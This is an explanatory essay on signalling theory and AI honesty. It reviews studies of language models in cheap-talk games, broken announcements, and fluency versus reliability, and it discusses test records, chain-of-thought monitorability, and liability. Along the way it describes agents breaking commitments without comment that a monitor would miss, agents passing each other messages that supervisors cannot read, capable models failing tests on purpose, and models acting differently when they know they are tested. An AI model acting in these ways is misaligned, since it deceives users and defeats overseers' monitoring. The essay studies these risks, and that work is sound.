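The models revealed less as their bias grew, as theory predicts, but always far more than they would in equilibrium. Instructions that stressed honesty and instructions to maximise payoff produced almost the same results.

Theory predicts vague messages, such as "low" or "high", but the models mostly stated the true value plus their bias. A minister who knows the bias can subtract it, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. This is not an equilibrium, because the adviser could then gain by exaggerating more, but the models did not exaggerate further.

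Even a minister who took the models' figures at face value would be only 0.12 too high at the largest bias, while the typical error in the most informative equilibrium is 0.19. The models' messages were therefore honest in the statistical sense, since a receiver gains by responding to them, although the figures were wrong. People who use a shop's chatbot have a harder task than the minister because they aren't told how large its bias is. If they think the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.12, the best they can do is subtract 0.06 and be wrong by 0.06 either way.

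The models may have revealed so much because they could not work out the vaguer strategy. To test this, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the eight models how many intervals the equilibrium has. Four of them were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Given that number, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often, and the other four models never did.

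Naming the right interval does not prove that a model worked it out, since the formula is standard and probably appears in the training data. The researchers also gave the models an interval count that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while the other models almost never did.

A mistake in the study's analysis shows that a receiver can miss information that a message contains. At the smallest bias, GPT-5.5 described all seven intervals almost perfectly, but the original analysis found only two. The analysis program had treated the 7 in "Interval 7" and the 0.51 in "between 0.51 and 0.74" as points on the same scale. The researchers found the error by reading the messages.

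Honesty gave the models a higher payoff here, so these results do not show that they put honesty above their own payoff. The statistical receiver had already learned to correct for each model's exaggeration, so an adviser would do better by revealing everything to it than by using the vague equilibrium messages. In 29 of 32 comparisons, telling a model the number of intervals made its own result worse. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not show what the models would do if vagueness gave the higher payoff.

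### Were the broken announcements broken promises?

The results of another experiment seem much worse. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games in which each player announces an action and then privately chooses what to do. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases.

In one game, five diners agree to split the bill. The expensive dish gives a diner $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while the cheap one gives $5 of enjoyment and costs $2. A diner who has announced "cheap" but orders the expensive dish gets $5 more enjoyment and pays $1.20 more, for a net gain of $3.80. The other four also pay $1.20 more each, so they lose $4.80 in total.

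Models departed from their announced actions 73% of the time on average when they could gain without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense. Some departures were unselfish. In a fishing game, models often caught fewer fish than they had announced, so that the lake would not collapse.

The models had not chosen their announcements, either. Shi and colleagues assigned every possible announcement in turn, so that all the models faced the same choices, and told each model to maximise its payout. A player that ignored its announcement would depart from it half the time in the three games with two actions and five sixths of the time in the three with six. If each game counts equally, the average is two thirds.

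GPT-5-mini departed from its announcements 66.7% of the time in groups of every size, the same rate as a player that ignored them. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly higher, at 68%, and Qwen3-30B was much lower, at 29%. The average of 56.6% suggests that the announcements influenced most models only a little.

A promise usually involves someone who chooses to make it and someone else who relies on it. Here the researchers made the choice, and nobody relied on it, because each model played alone against a written list of announcements. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, count keeping a promise as a form of honesty, but note that bluffing in poker is not dishonest, because the game allows it. A model told to maximise its payout, in a game where announcements are not binding, seems closer to a poker player who bluffs than to someone who breaks a promise.

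The result still matters to a business that gives an AI agent a commitment to carry out. An employee who takes over a customer from a colleague has to honour what the colleague agreed, and the business would expect the same of the agent. The experiment suggests that an agent instructed to maximise profit may disregard the agreement unless it is also instructed to keep its word.

Shi and colleagues argue that models which depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own as well. This does not follow, because a model that writes its own announcement could choose one it will keep or one that will mislead the other players, and the experiment tests neither case.

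The researchers also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 departures. For most models, most explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking an announcement. The instructions asked for only brief reasoning, so a model might have considered the announcement without mentioning it. But if models often disregard commitments without comment, a monitor that looks for talk of lying or betrayal will miss most of these cases.

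### Does talk make AI agents steadier?

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small language models play ten rounds of one of four games. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In half of the 19,200 pairs, each player wrote the other one non-binding sentence before every round.

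Lorè and colleagues compared play with and without messages across 96 combinations of model, game and setting, such as business or international relations. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages made play steadier in 71 combinations and less steady in five. Players who exchanged messages also chose the mutually beneficial action more often and earned more.

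Most of the change came from two of the four models. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3 switched more than 90% of the time, and both players in a pair often switched at the same time. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma 2 and 8 for Falcon 3. All four are far smaller than the leading models, which may not alternate like this even without messages.

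A player can also be steady without being honest, for example by promising to cooperate before every round and then defecting every time. A player that alternates between cooperating and defecting counts as unsteady by this measure, although anyone who notices the pattern can predict its next move. The experiment therefore shows that messages can make agents play more steadily, but not that the agents do what they say.

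Messages may not have the same effect on other models. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues ran 26,880 games with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large for *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026). Messages often changed how much the agents cooperated, but the direction and size of the change depended on the model. When both agents were told to be selfish, messages tended to reduce cooperation.

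In some of these games, the agents could send only ten short numbers, with no assigned meaning. The numbers they chose were far from random and often repeated the game's payoffs. In single-round games, the receiving agent's action depended on the numbers its partner had written, but not on random numbers the researchers inserted. Buscemi and colleagues found the agents' numbers hard to interpret. Two AI agents may therefore be able to inform each other with messages from which their human supervisors learn almost nothing.

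### Fluency and confidence

People often judge an adviser by how fluently and confidently they speak. This can work with people because someone who has never studied medicine struggles to talk like a doctor for long. But writing fluently is no harder for a language model when it is wrong than when it is right, so fluency cannot separate its good answers from its bad ones.

In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses signalling theory to describe a problem for users of AI systems. A system can produce good work or defective work that looks equally good, and the user must tell them apart. Telling them apart takes more effort for people who know little about the subject, who are also the most likely to need advice.

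Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and acting on a wrong answer costs a user $100. Checking every answer would save an average of $5 per answer. That is worthwhile for an expert who can check an answer with $2 worth of time, but not for a beginner who needs $10 worth. The beginner is right to accept every answer, even though about 1 in 20 will be wrong. If a wrong answer cost $1,000, both should check.

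Developers may not have enough reason to correct this. Hila argues that a company that profits when people use its system more can gain from making the system sound trustworthy or agree with its users, even if its answers don't improve. Each user saves time by passing on AI work without checking it, but all users suffer as errors spread through the work they rely on. Hila suggests that users demand sources and other evidence, and that institutions require disclosure and back it with audits and penalties. The argument is theoretical, with no data on how common these problems are.

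An AI system's stated confidence can become useful if someone compares it with results. Suppose a system gives a probability with each answer, and it was right on 90% of the thousands of test questions where that probability was 90%. A user then has reason to take its next "90%" seriously on similar questions.

### Test records and internal states

A test of ability comes close to being an index. If the tester keeps the problems secret and prevents cheating, a model cannot solve problems beyond its ability, even when appearing capable would be useful. Failing the test is less informative, because a capable model can give wrong answers on purpose.

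Honesty is harder to test, because a model that lies in some situations can tell the truth in the test. Even a long record of true reports leaves some doubt, since a model that makes false reports 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of making none in 300 tests. If the model can tell when it is being tested, a perfect record may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, the numbers it computes between reading a question and writing an answer. An internal state is better evidence if changing it changes what the model does. Lorè and colleagues found a component of Qwen's and Falcon's internal states that reflected whether a message stressed mutual benefit or self-interest. Removing this component made the models switch actions more often, so it affected behaviour, but it did not show whether any message was true.

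A model's internal states begin as cues, like the mileage reading on a used car, and both can become unreliable when a particular reading is rewarded. If developers reward a model whenever its internal states look honest, training may change how those states look without making the model more honest.

The same problem affects the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that this reasoning is becoming less reliable evidence of what a model is doing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) points to two causes: better-trained models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of training give them more control over what they write.

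### Deposits and liability

When a message is hard to check, the people behind the AI system can stake something on its truth. Suppose a shop's chatbot makes a false claim that earns the shop $50 if the customer never finds out, and customers discover 5% of such claims. The shop loses money on average only if the penalty for each discovered claim is more than $950.

With a penalty of $2,000, each false claim costs the shop $52.50 on average. A chatbot that makes 20 false claims in 1,000 conversations costs it $1,050, compared with $52.50 for one that makes a single false claim. The shop should be willing to pay almost $1,000 more per 1,000 conversations for the more honest chatbot, and developers can earn that money by building one. The shop needs a reliable test record to tell which chatbot is more honest.

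It also matters who is liable. If only the shop pays, it can change its instructions or switch models, but it cannot retrain the model. If only the developer pays, the shop can tell the chatbot to exaggerate and keep the profit. Dividing liability by who caused the false claim would give both a reason to prevent it, although a court may find it hard to tell whether the instructions or the training caused it.

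Liability does not deter an operator who has no money or can't be traced. An online marketplace could require the operator of each AI agent to pay a deposit before the agent starts trading, and use it to compensate anyone the agent deceives. An operator whose agent deceived someone could delete it and start another under a new name, but would still lose the deposit.

### Honesty and alignment

An AI system is *aligned* if it acts on the right human values. The philosopher N. G. Laskowski argues that an honest AI system is an aligned one. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues disagree, even though they set a demanding standard for honesty. They define an honest act as one that gives another party good reason to trust the agent to cooperate in their shared activity.

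A true statement can still fail to meet this standard. In one story, Saint Athanasius is rowing along a river when his persecutors, who do not recognise him, ask where Athanasius is. He replies, "Not far away," which is true but meant to mislead, and rows past. A speaker must also consider what the listener will do with the answer. Someone who has read a favourable weather forecast can tell a friend to leave the umbrella at home, but should be more careful if the friend is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain.

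Honesty also requires different things of speakers in different roles. A lawyer who keeps quiet in court about facts that would hurt a client is not being dishonest, but a friend who keeps quiet about similar facts might be. People use the same chatbot as a legal adviser, a teacher and a friend, sometimes in one conversation. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that developers cannot safely train a chatbot to be honest until they decide which role it has.

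Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also distinguish trust from reliance. People rely on an alarm clock, but it does not betray them if it fails to ring. Because they tie honesty to trust, they think the word "honest" applies only to systems that it makes sense to treat as persons. They therefore object to a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to make AI safe by building an honest predictor that is not an agent. They would call such a system reliable instead. In signalling theory, even a frog's croak can be honest, so the predictor's output would count as honest if it correlated closely enough with the facts.

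Their main argument against Laskowski is that other values sometimes outweigh honesty. If a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding, it may be right to lie, but a system that always put honesty first would give the victim away.

Signalling theory suggests a further reason why honesty is not enough. An honest signal reveals the signaller's type but does not improve it. An owner's admission that a car is bad is useful because the buyer can walk away, but the car is still bad. Similarly, if a model honestly reports that it would misuse access to a company's bank account, the company can refuse it access, but it still has a model that would misuse that access.
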